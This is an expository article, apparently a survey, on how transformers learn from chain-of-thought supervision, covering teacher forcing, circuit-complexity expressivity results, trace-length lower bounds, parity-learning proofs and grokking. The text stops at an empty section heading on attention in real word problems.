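# How Transformers Learn from Chain-of-Thought Supervision

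## What chain-of-thought supervision is and how its learning is studied

Chain-of-thought supervision trains a language model to reproduce worked solutions, which contain the intermediate steps between a question and its final answer, followed by the answer. Those steps are the chain of thought (CoT), and one particular sequence of them is a trace. The alternative is direct-answer training, which learning theorists call end-to-end supervision and which uses only the question and the answer. Written steps often raise accuracy on mathematics and logic problems, and developers use them widely. Researchers agree much less about why the steps help, and in particular about what a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, learns from them during training.

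### One question, two training targets

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis et al., 2025) gives the example of asking a model which of Alice, Bob and Chloe is the tallest. Their heights are 65, 72 and 68, respectively. The question doesn't include these numbers, so the model has to recall them from separate facts presented earlier in training. The target text is "Bob" in direct-answer training and "65 72 68 Bob" under CoT supervision.

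A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. In most models a token is a word or a fragment of one, but Pengmei and colleagues gave every name, attribute and number its own token. The model performs one operation, next-token prediction, which uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. To produce a longer text, the software appends the chosen token and runs the same model again on the lengthened sequence. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, write this as one function applied repeatedly to its own growing output. In their notation, the last token is the answer, and the tokens the model wrote before it are intermediate work.

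A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feedforward network. Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a query, compares it with the keys of the positions up to and including itself, and takes in a mixture of their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The feedforward network then transforms each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position.

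The number of layers is fixed, at 12 in Pengmei and colleagues' model. When the target is a direct answer, those 12 layers have to retrieve three heights from the weights and compare them before the model outputs its first token. When the target includes a trace, the model can retrieve the heights one at a time, and by the time it has to output Bob's name, attention can retrieve 65, 72 and 68 from the trace.

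Direct-answer training adjusts the weights to maximize

log p(answer | question).

CoT supervision maximizes

log p(trace | question) + log p(answer | trace, question).

The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so each token of the trace contributes its own term: one for 65 given the question, one for 72 given the question and 65, and so on up to Bob. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, makes many small changes to the weights, each in a direction that improves the objective on a batch of examples.

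The answer term, log p(answer | trace, question), uses the correct trace from the training data. This is an example of teacher forcing, in which each prediction is conditioned on the correct earlier tokens rather than the model's own. At test time, the model has to continue from the trace it wrote. Suppose it mistakenly writes 75 for Alice. It may then compare the three written numbers correctly and answer "Alice", or it may answer "Bob" from the stored heights without using the written numbers. The training data never pair this question with that trace, so a perfect score on the objective is compatible with either behavior.

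In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish teacher-forced training from generation from the model's own output, and they found another problem in the mismatch between the two. As *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) summarizes it, the correct earlier tokens can reveal the later ones, so the model learns to copy the easy tokens and gets too little signal about the early decision that required planning. At test time it gets that decision wrong, which leads to further errors.

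Training and testing also count errors differently. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) point out in *CoT Information* that training penalizes any mistake in the trace or the answer, while the test usually scores only the answer. A model that gets the whole sequence right must also get the answer right, but a model that writes three wrong heights and then the correct answer, "Bob", still passes the test. They call this asymmetry the central challenge for a theory of CoT supervision, because standard learning theory assumes that training and testing measure the same thing.

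### Where the method came from

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) trained language models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the target text worked through the addition digit by digit: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; 2 + 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8; the answer is 86. The models were trained on sums of up to eight digits and tested on sums of nine and ten. Models without the scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while those with it did better the larger they were.

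Chain-of-thought prompting followed within weeks. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight worked examples before a new question, without changing the model's weights. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model continued in the same manner and set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Among the models of the time, only those with around 100 billion parameters or more showed gains; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues credited earlier researchers who had trained models on written rationales from 2017 onward, before the method had its current name.

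Prompting a model for steps and training it on steps are easy to confuse because the output looks the same. Prompting draws on abilities the model gained in earlier training, so experiments that use only prompts cannot show how it gained them. Supervised training on steps changes the weights and requires reasoning traces. Altabaa and colleagues list the usual sources as human experts and textbooks, filtered output from another model, and, for tasks with a known algorithm, a program. Reinforcement learning can work without supplied traces. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI had a model write its own and rewarded it for correct final answers and for keeping to a format. Current practice often mixes these methods, which is one reason researchers who want to know what the traces contribute tend to build simpler systems instead of studying large commercial models.

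### Proofs about simplified models

Some theorems concern sample complexity, the number of examples needed for learning. Yang and colleagues analyze a learner that picks any transformer consistent with every step of every training trace. They show that the number of examples it needs grows roughly with the number of layers times the number of weights, but only logarithmically with trace length. They do not address whether any practical procedure could find such a transformer.

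Theorems about training dynamics address that omitted part by analyzing gradient descent itself, but in less realistic settings. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* (2026) proves that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero on its task for a one-layer transformer whose value matrix stays fixed throughout training. This common simplification isolates how the model learns which tokens to attend to.

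Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, instead solve for the weights at which training ends. Their traces are successive estimates in a linear regression problem, each a little closer to the solution. The model is one attention layer without softmax, and all but one of the matrices that affect its output are fixed by assumption. It learns to predict the next estimate from the correct current one, but then has to run on its own estimates. Teacher forcing creates this mismatch, and they calculate its effect. Depending on the number of examples in the prompt and the amount of trace data, the model recovers the correct procedure, settles at a bounded error, or drifts away at one of two rates. They also trained less restricted attention models and found the same qualitative behavior. This check matters because the theorem covers only the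 simplified model, and whether the mechanism carries over to a full transformer is an empirical question.

### Small transformers trained from scratch

A second line of work trains complete transformers, small enough to retrain many times, on artificial data. Pengmei and colleagues invented 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each and trained models on questions about them for up to 200,000 steps. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same questions, varying only whether the target included the chain-of-thought trace. Because they had made up every fact, they knew exactly what each model's training data contained.

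That control makes it possible to run an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses cases that differ systematically from the training cases. All models saw the individual facts about every entity during training, but the questions that combine facts, such as who is tallest, covered only 90 percent of the entities. The test asked such questions about the remaining 10 percent, so memorized answers could not help. On questions that chain two lookups (where someone works, then which city that company is in), the model trained with traces scored 100 percent for the held-out entities and the direct-answer model scored zero. Both kinds of model were perfect for familiar entities, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference.

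On the tallest-of-three question the gap was modest, 96 percent against 91, but the model with traces learned faster with the largest amount of training data. Its fitted curve reached half its final height after about 12,000 steps, compared with about 65,000 for the direct-answer model.

Similar delays occur in grokking, where accuracy on unseen cases rises suddenly, long after the model has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. The model fitted the training half in under 1,000 steps but solved the other half only after nearly a million. Anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the model could only memorize. If a comparison between CoT supervision and direct-answer training ends too early,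 a difference in learning speed can likewise look like a difference in ability. Pengmei and colleagues also describe their curves as grokking, though their test is harder, since Power and colleagues drew the unseen cases at random from the same table.

A grokking curve is weak evidence of what caused it. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied a simple model in which one faint feature determines the correct label and many irrelevant features allow memorization. The strength of the useful feature, the starting weights and the number of examples can each produce a similar-looking delay through a different mechanism. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that earlier work had linked to grokking, was unnecessary in this model, and too much of it prevented the model from reaching the target accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)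 warns that a score with a sharp threshold can make steady improvement look like a jump.

Controlling the experiments this closely takes them further from ordinary language. Pengmei and colleagues acknowledge that they used one model size and that their setup leaves out the effect of large-scale pretraining.

### Looking inside the network

Accuracy curves show when a model starts to succeed, but not how. To find out, researchers examine the hidden states of small and large models, hoping to identify a circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out a recognizable computation.

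A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information off a hidden state while the model's weights stay frozen. If a probe at layer 6 can identify the tallest person, the hidden state there contains that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching, also called causal tracing, tests for use. Pengmei and colleagues first run the model on a clean question and record the log-probability of the correct answer. They run it again on a corrupted version, with one token of the question replaced. Then they repeat the clean run, but at one position and one layer they overwrite the hidden state with its counterpart from the corrupted run. The causal effect of that state is the resulting loss:

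log p(answer | clean run) − log p(answer | patched run).

A large loss means that the state mattered for this answer.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain what each kind of evidence can establish, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. Even if a probe predicts refusal from one layer, an earlier layer may be causing both the refusal and the signal the probe detects. If overwriting the layer changes the refusal rate, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested, but it may not be the only mechanism or work the same way on new prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists common assumptions in patching studies, including that the chosen components cover every causal route and that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel one.

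These cautions apply to CoT. In the models that Pengmei and colleagues trained with traces on the comparison task, probes could recover the answer at every depth, but patching found no clear link between individual tokens and the answer. It may be that no single state matters much because several carry the same information, but patching one state at a time cannot confirm this.

Intervening on the written trace is simpler. An experimenter can change Bob's 72 to 60, let the model finish, and see whether the answer switches to Chloe.

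### Four accounts of why the steps help

The explanations on offer fall into roughly four groups.

- Added computation: each written token sends the work through all the layers again, so a transformer of fixed depth can carry out longer sequences of operations than it could before a single answer.
- A usable training signal: steps divide a target that gives gradient descent almost no direction, such as the parity of an unknown subset of bits, into parts that it can learn.
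- Reusable sub-procedures: steps train separate operations, such as looking up a height or comparing two numbers, which the model can recombine in cases it has never met.
- Form over meaning: the length, order and layout of the steps do most of the work, and their content does less than a human reader would suppose.

More than one of these can hold at once. Altabaa and colleagues distinguish what a transformer can represent from how fast it learns, and a task may be hard for either reason. Nye and colleagues had the added-computation idea in 2021. In an early test of it, Wei and colleagues prompted models to write a row of dots instead of the steps, and found about the same accuracy as with no steps. But those models had never learned to use the dots, so training might still make them useful.

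The accounts give different answers to four questions. The first is whether the benefit survives when the written steps are removed. It should disappear if the steps supply computation that one pass through the layers cannot, but some of it may remain if they mainly guided gradient descent. The second is whether the answer depends on the steps, so that changing a written height from 72 to 60 changes the name the model gives. A model that has learned to compare written heights should follow the edit, but one that has gained only from the layout need not. The third is whether the procedure works on problems longer than any in training, which would be expected if the model learned reusable operations but not if it memorized a format. The fourth is whether someone must supply correct steps, or whether wrong steps in the right format, or a reward for the final answer alone, can produce the same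 benefit.

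## The view that written steps add computation

On this view, the fixed number of layers limits what a transformer can compute when it answers directly. A longer question gives it more positions to process in parallel but no more layers. Each written token, however, lets the next pass start from a result that the previous pass needed every layer to reach. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an "effective depth" that grows in proportion to the length of the trace. If these papers are right, direct-answer training fails on some tasks no matter how much data it uses.

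### A chain of lookups

Suppose a table maps 1 to 4, 2 to 5, 3 to 6, 4 to 2, 5 to 3 and 6 to 1. Starting from 1, four lookups give 4, 2, 5 and finally 3. Each lookup after the first has to wait for the previous one to finish, because the previous result determines which entry to read.

A model that writes "4 2 5 3" repeats one operation on every pass. It uses attention to find the entry given by the last token, then writes what that entry contains. The same few layers are enough for 4 lookups or 400. A model that must answer at once has to do every lookup within its layers. If each lookup takes one layer, a 12-layer model can do only 12. A faster method is to compute where two lookups lead from every entry, then combine those results into jumps of four, then eight, which covers k lookups in about log₂ k rounds. With this method, 400 lookups take nine rounds, but the number of layers is fixed,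 so a large enough k still needs more rounds than the model can perform.

Computer scientists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into output bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another even on unlimited parallel hardware. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) applies a version of depth to Google's open Gemma 3 models. For one pass at maximum input length, it finds a depth of at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. These figures count elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and they are upper bounds because a shallower circuit for the same function may exist.

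### What a given number of steps buys

The main theorems concern the class of problems that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve as the input length n grows. "Polynomial" below means growing no faster than some fixed power of n.

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may read any number of inputs. Such circuits can detect whether any bit is 1, but on long inputs they cannot tell an odd count from an even one.
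- TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1. With these a circuit can count.
- NC¹ limits each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow like log n. It contains TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that it is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it.
- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory of about log n bits, enough to keep track of a few positions in the input.
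- Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize in one reading.
- P contains everything a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Earlier work had shown that a single pass is inside TC⁰ if the model has log precision, meaning that its numbers have about log n bits. Feng and colleagues built on this by proving that two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime, are each at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then for any fixed depth and polynomial width, there is a problem size at which no log-precision transformer of that depth and width can answer every case directly. If the transformer writes out the working in ordinary notation, constant width is enough at every size, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations.

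*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute. Li and colleagues studied the same question for constant precision, where the number of bits per value stays fixed as the input grows.

| Written steps | Merrill and Sabharwal, log precision | Li and colleagues, constant precision |
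|---|---|---|
| None | Within TC⁰ | Within AC⁰ |
| About log n | Within L | Still within AC⁰ |
| About n | All regular languages | Anything a circuit with about n gates can compute, including all regular languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Exactly the problems with polynomial-size circuits |

Li and colleagues explain why a trace of logarithmic length adds almost no computational power. A circuit can try every possible trace in parallel and keep the one in which each token follows from those before it. Ten binary tokens, for example, can form only 1,024 traces. When the trace has about log n tokens, the number of candidates is polynomial in n, so the circuit stays within its size limit without getting deeper. With n tokens, the number of candidates is exponential, and the circuit would be too large. A linear trace is also just long enough to record a finite-state machine's state after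 each input symbol, which lets the transformer recognize the regular languages.

To prove what a trace makes possible, both papers construct a transformer's weights directly. Merrill and Sabharwal use one token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Their construction needs idealized attention, which is split equally among the best-matching positions, and a modified form of the normalization that transformers apply between operations. Li and colleagues use one token for each gate of a circuit. The vector that marks each position stores the type of the next gate and the location of its inputs, so the weights contain the circuit's wiring diagram, which differs for each input length. The proof gives no reason to expect that gradient descent would find this diagram.

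### The fewest steps a task needs

If steps supply computation, some tasks should have a minimum trace length. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves such minimums, without relying on any unproved conjecture, for models in which each attention head reads exactly one position. One task is computing the parity of the whole input, which is a different problem from the parity task in which the learner must also discover which bits count. Fixing a well-chosen fraction of the input bits can hold every head's attention on those bits, so that each written token depends on only a few of the remaining ones. If the trace is much shorter than the input, fixing those few bits for every token determines the answer while most of the rest are still free. But parity is never determined until every bit is fixed, so the trace must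 grow at least in proportion to the input. The same method gives linear minimums for finding a median and for computing the middle digit of a product. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity for inputs of up to 500 bits and kept only every k-th step of the trace, the models could still do the task up to a k of about 3.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, restrict information flow instead. In their model, wherever the text is divided, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of attended tokens can pass from the earlier part to the later. They prove that the trace must grow at least linearly with the input for three tasks: deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers that sum with the last one to zero in modular arithmetic, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. The lookup chain also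 needs a trace once k is allowed to grow, but k tokens are enough, however large the table.

These minimums depend heavily on the idealization, as parity shows. Parity needs a linear trace under Amiri and colleagues' assumptions but no trace under Tomlinson and colleagues', because a single bit, recording whether the count so far is odd or even, can cross any cut. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) reports that a predictor that can add up all its inputs at once needs about log n tokens. None of these three results can be taken as the minimum for a commercial model.

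### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

An expressivity theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but training starts from random weights and may never reach them. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) proves that a task can be easy to represent and hard to learn, and experiments show the same gap. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to combine long sequences of operations drawn from various mathematical groups. For one group, a fixed-depth circuit exists that gets every answer right, but models trained without a trace reached 25 percent accuracy on sequences of 128 operations. A model would get the same score by working out the part of the answer that depends only on counts and guessing the rest.

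Malach's theorem covers learning as well as representation, and for a much weaker model than a transformer. His predictor is linear: it scores each possible next token by a weighted sum over the tokens so far and picks the highest. Such a predictor famously cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. A single intermediate token removes the obstacle. Let the predictor first write a = 1 if both bits are 1 and a = 0 otherwise, and then write 1 if

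x₁ + x₂ − 2a ≥ 1.

Each rule is linear, and picking the top-scoring token adds a non-linear step between rules. A circuit of T such gates can therefore be written as a trace of T tokens. Standard algorithms can learn each linear rule efficiently from examples, so for any function computable in polynomial time, there is a dataset of traces from which a linear predictor learns to approximate it. To keep the error of the whole trace below ε, the learner has to keep each step's error below about ε/T, so longer traces require more examples.

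Each training example has to contain the intermediate values of a procedure that computes the target, ordered so that each token is a simple function of the earlier ones. Question-answer pairs alone are not enough, and neither is a fluent explanation that leaves out the hard part. In effect, whoever writes the traces must already have the algorithm. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its "length complexity", and shows for parities that a richer class of predictors can use fewer tokens, but that training time then rises exponentially.

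He also trained a 775-million-parameter network without attention on four-digit multiplication, with every elementary operation written out. It got 96.9 percent of products exactly right, the same as a 7-billion-parameter transformer trained on less detailed working. A 70-million-parameter transformer trained on his traces got only 72 percent of individual digits right, so the choice of model still matters even when the traces are good.

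Traces could help by giving the learner more labels or by giving the model more passes. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues compared direct-answer training and CoT supervision with a third condition, in which models were trained to predict the intermediate results at the positions of the input tokens, without those results being fed back. These models received the extra labels but had no extra passes. On composing long sequences of permutations of five objects, only CoT supervision worked well, and accuracy without it mostly stayed around 20 percent, the level of guessing. On addition modulo 7, which a shallow circuit can do, the extra labels were enough for shallow models at moderate lengths, but CoT supervision still did better, particularly on long inputs.

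### Failures that a lack of depth cannot explain

That last result points to the main objection, which is that models often fail without CoT on tasks that one pass has ample depth to solve. Tomlinson and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lists of up to 101 bits and asked whether ones outnumbered zeros, which a single majority gate can compute. Without reasoning, accuracy fell to chance as the lists grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in line with the length of the list. Amiri and colleagues raise the same difficulty about parity and multiplication, both of which lie in TC⁰. They cite a training-based explanation, in which weights that make the output sensitive to every input bit sit in very narrow valleys of the loss that gradient descent rarely finds on long inputs, and a trace makes these valleys much wider. Pengmei and colleagues'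 direct-answer model also failed on two lookups for held-out entities, though its 12 layers provide ample depth for them.

So extra serial depth can't be the whole benefit of a trace. Defenders reply that it is still indispensable for some tasks. He et al. define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuit with majority gates can reach. If an experimenter replaces a trained model's trace with text that does not depend on the trace, the model has only a fixed number of passes left. Together these passes still form a fixed-depth circuit, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. This holds however the model was trained. The same limit applies to a model given a fixed number of filler tokens and to one that has internalized its steps and answers in one pass.

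In their test case, a model must compute the net effect of n rotations drawn from a set of 60. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each rotation were perfect at every length up to 128. When this written trace was replaced, they scored between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the 1.67 percent expected from guessing. Models trained without a trace, but with the correct running result as a label at every position, were accurate up to about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Since these models had a label for every step, He and colleagues rule out a shortage of training signal as the cause of the failures.

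The reply has two weak points. First, the theorem about replaced traces needs no conjecture, but the claim that the ceiling for rotations equals guessing depends on one. The problem lies in NC¹, so a proof that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve it would also prove that the two classes differ. Second, the theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit, while a deep model may handle every length that occurs in practice. The length at which the limit takes effect depends on the model's depth. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that the serial depth of open-weight models mostly tracks their number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years.

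Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models the rotation problem in words. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, answered 62 percent of four-rotation problems correctly with its full trace, and no model exceeded 3 percent without one. But the models did just as badly without a trace on two other groups whose ceiling is 100 percent, and four operations are few enough for even the two-layer transformer to follow. A shortage of layers therefore does not explain why the Qwen3 models failed at that length.

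## The view that written steps give gradient descent a usable signal

Even a transformer deep enough to compute an answer may fail to learn how from the training signal. When the answer depends on many parts of the question at once, gradient descent may get almost no indication of which weights to change. Each intermediate step can provide a clear signal.

Most of the theory about training uses one test case, the parity task. The input is n random bits, and the answer depends on k of them, always in the same unknown positions. It is 1 if those k bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* proves that a one-layer transformer can compute this answer directly, at least when k is smaller than n by a certain power of log n, so having too few layers cannot explain why a model fails to learn parity in that range.

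### Three secret bits

In an example with five input bits, the first, second and fourth are secret. For the input 0 1 0 1 0, the secret bits are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0. Direct-answer training gives the model only the input and the final 0.

No single bit helps a learner predict the answer. When the first bit is 1, the answer is 1 if the other two secret bits match and 0 if they differ, and the two cases are equally likely. When the first bit is 0, the answers are reversed and the odds are the same. The first bit therefore agrees with the answer on exactly half of all inputs, and so does the third bit, which is irrelevant. Pairs of bits don't help either, because every pair leaves out at least one secret bit, which can flip the answer. Only the three secret bits together predict it. A learner searching for them has 10 possible sets of three to check among five bits, but with 20 secret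 bits among 100, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets.

Gradient descent has the same problem. If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, parity becomes multiplication and the answer is y = x₁x₂x₄. For a predictor that adds up weighted bits and starts with every weight at zero, the initial gradient of the squared error with respect to the weight on bit j is proportional to the average of y·xⱼ over the data. Over all inputs, that average is zero for every j, so the update is no larger for the secret bits than for the irrelevant ones.

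A trace can record the running parity: the first secret bit, then the parity of the first two, then the parity of all three. For the input above, the target text becomes 0, 1, 0. The second token always equals the second secret bit if the model has just written 0, and is always the opposite of that bit if the model has just written 1. Each of the other input bits still matches the second token only half the time. One search over all sets of k bits therefore becomes k searches over single bits, which for 20 secret bits out of 100 means about 2,000 candidates in total.

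The learner has to separate the examples by current token, because across all examples the second bit agrees with the next token only half the time. Agreement in one group cancels disagreement in the other. Every proof that training succeeds on parity needs some way to separate the two groups.

### The first proof, in recurrent networks

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that intermediate steps make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable for a neural network. Earlier theorems had shown only that learning fails without them. The proof uses an Elman network, an older recurrent design that reads one token at a time and updates a single hidden state. The network must learn to compute the parity of half of the input bits without being told which half.

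Their trace is a binary tree instead of a running total. With eight secret bits, the model writes the parities of four pairs, combines those into two parities of four bits each, and then writes the answer. Their bound on the amount of training grows polynomially with sequence length but exponentially with the number of earlier values that a token depends on. The tree keeps that number at two, however long the input is. Without the tree, the answer depends on n/2 bits at once, and the bound becomes exponential.

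Wies and colleagues train with teacher forcing, so they also have to show that the network works when it is given its own output. Until the network makes a mistake, its input contains the same correct steps as in training, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the probabilities of an error at each step.

For the comparison, they rely on an existing theorem showing that training on direct answers leaves the error near that of guessing unless the number of gradient updates is exponential in n. They also extend the positive result from parity to every function computable in polynomial time, using one token for each gate of a circuit that computes the function. Malach later used the same kind of trace for linear predictors.

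The proof covers only recurrent networks, but Wies and colleagues also ran the experiment on a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model at the time. Without intermediate steps, the model had learned nothing about the 32-bit task after more than two million updates, but it learned the task easily with them. Its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a while, then rose quickly to almost perfect, which they compare to grokking.

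### Why the answer alone gives almost no gradient

Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that, with gradient-based training on a finite dataset, parity is hard to learn without intermediate steps, but a transformer can learn it efficiently with them.

Their negative theorem applies to any learner that works from slightly inaccurate gradients. At each update, the learner queries an oracle, which returns the gradient with an error of limited size. The oracle may choose the most damaging error within that limit.

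Even a tiny error can be fatal, because the gradient barely depends on which bits are secret. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. One gradient cannot correlate strongly with a huge number of mutually uncorrelated targets. An earlier inequality makes this exact: as the secret set varies, the variance of the gradient is at most

G² / (number of possible secret sets),

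where G limits the size of the model's own gradients. With 32 secret bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets. Changing the secret therefore typically moves the gradient by less than a billionth of G, and an error of that size can hide the difference.

That calculation averages over all possible inputs. In a finite dataset, different parities are correlated by chance, which weakens the guarantee. Kim and Suzuki prove that with exponentially many examples, any polynomial number of queries leaves the squared error almost the same as that of a model that always outputs zero. With polynomially many examples, the proven gap between direct-answer training and training with steps is much smaller. At slightly more than n¹¹ examples, direct-answer training needs a number of updates that grows as a small power of n, while training with steps needs one update.

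### Finding the right positions in one update

In the positive theorem, the model writes the binary tree of two-bit parities, again with bits of +1 and −1. Kim and Suzuki fix the feedforward network in advance to a function φ for which φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If attention divides its weight equally between two bits a and b, φ receives their average. The average is 0 when the bits differ and 1 or −1 when they match, so φ returns the product ab. The model can therefore compute a two-bit parity from the start and has to learn only which two earlier positions to read at each step.

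Attention starts out uniform, so each step initially averages everything before it. The gradient for a step contains terms that multiply its correct output by two earlier tokens and average the product over the dataset. If those tokens are the two that the step should combine, the product is +1 in every example. For other pairs, the product is sometimes +1 and sometimes −1, and these values nearly cancel in the average. The product also removes the problem of the two groups because it takes the other token into account.

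Kim and Suzuki use about n^(2+ε) examples, where ε is any positive constant. The gradient is then of order n⁻² on the two correct positions and at most of order n^(−2−ε/8) on every other position. Multiplying these gradients by the learning rate, about n^(2+ε/16), gives weights of about n^(ε/16) on the correct positions and at most about n^(−ε/16) on the others. For large enough n, softmax then puts nearly all the attention on the correct pair. This happens at every step of the trace in the same update, because teacher forcing gives each step correct inputs from the beginning.

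If the model trains on its own output instead, the upper levels of the tree receive no useful training signal until the model has learned the lower levels. Kim and Suzuki prove that it can still succeed in log₂ k updates, or five for 32 secret bits, by learning one level per update. Their proof lets each level read only the levels below it, rounds the weights to whole numbers and adds a self-consistency check.

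The check runs the model on extra random, unlabeled inputs. An untrained level averages many unrelated bits, gets roughly zero, and so outputs nearly −1 every time. When a level does this on all the extra inputs, a filter blanks whatever depends on it. The check detects untrained levels but not individual wrong steps. The loss still compares every intermediate value with the correct one, so someone has to supply the steps even without teacher forcing.

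Their experiments used 64-bit inputs, 100,000 examples and ordinary small learning rates. With 32 secret bits, the model trained only on final answers never did better than always giving the same output. This model is a useful control because it applied the transformer to its own output 31 times before answering, so it had the extra passes central to the added-computation account and lacked only the intermediate labels. This is the reverse of Li and colleagues' 2024 control.

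Labels for every step were not always enough either. When the model trained on its own output without the self-consistency check, it improved on the intermediate steps but never gave a useful answer, and it eventually became unstable. It solved the task with either teacher forcing or the check. With the check, the loss fell in visible stages as one level after another began to work.

### How attention settles on one bit

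*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* analyzes mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, in which each update uses a small batch of examples. It counts examples instead of updates, and uses the running-parity trace from the three-bit case.

Its lower bound for direct-answer training assumes a transformer with a fixed number of layers, a constant number of passes through the data, and less than roughly n × k bits of memory for the whole procedure. Reaching any accuracy above 50 percent then takes 2^Ω(k) examples, a number that grows exponentially with k. The learner keeps only what fits in its weights, which is too little information about past examples to work out the secret set.

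When trained with traces, a one-layer transformer within the same size limit reaches perfect accuracy after a constant number of updates, using a number of examples nearly proportional to n. The proof follows the transformer's weights through three phases.

Training begins with uniform attention and a feedforward network that ignores attention's output. The starting weights, chosen for the proof, also make different neurons active for each combination of position and current token. The network therefore acts as a separate linear predictor for each combination, which keeps the two groups of examples separate. Within each group, one input bit correlates with the next token, and the feedforward weights learn that correlation.

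Once those weights are no longer zero, attention also receives a gradient. The gradient is largest for the position whose bit contributes most to the correct prediction, so that position's attention weight grows until it is nearly all of the total, a pattern called one-hot. In the theorem, every attention weight ends up within 1/n⁸ of its one-hot value.

The feedforward network now receives the right bit at each step and only has to learn how to combine it with the current token. For a given current token, that mapping is linear, and one more update is enough to learn it. Without a chain-of-thought trace, training stalls in the first phase because no single input bit correlates with the answer, so the feedforward weights learn nothing that could direct attention.

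The experiments replaced the simplified network with GPT-2-style transformers that had one to four layers and one to four attention heads. With 30 input bits, of which one to four were secret, they measured how many examples each model saw before it first reached perfect accuracy, up to a limit of 10 million. Without traces, this number grew exponentially with the number of secret bits at every model size, and adding traces made it far lower. A one-layer, one-head model was then given 100 input bits. With traces, it learned every secret set tested, from 20 bits up to all 100, and the number of examples grew roughly in proportion to the number of secret bits. Without traces, it ran out of examples at four secret bits. In another trained model, with 20 secret bits out of 40, each written token attended mainly to the one secret bit it had to add.

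Those runs used fresh examples for every update. Repeating examples narrows the gap, which is consistent with the theorem because it covers only a constant number of passes. With 20 input bits and six secret ones, almost all the model sizes tested learned parity without traces after up to 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples. With traces, five passes were enough. In a direct-answer run on 50,000 examples, the loss stayed flat for a long time while attention gradually concentrated. Accuracy jumped once all the heads were concentrated. A model can therefore make steady internal progress during a delay that looks like grokking.

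The same model failed when the researchers gave it a million examples instead of 50,000. Kim and Suzuki's lower bound also becomes stronger as the dataset grows, though the two effects may have different causes.

### Attention on real word problems

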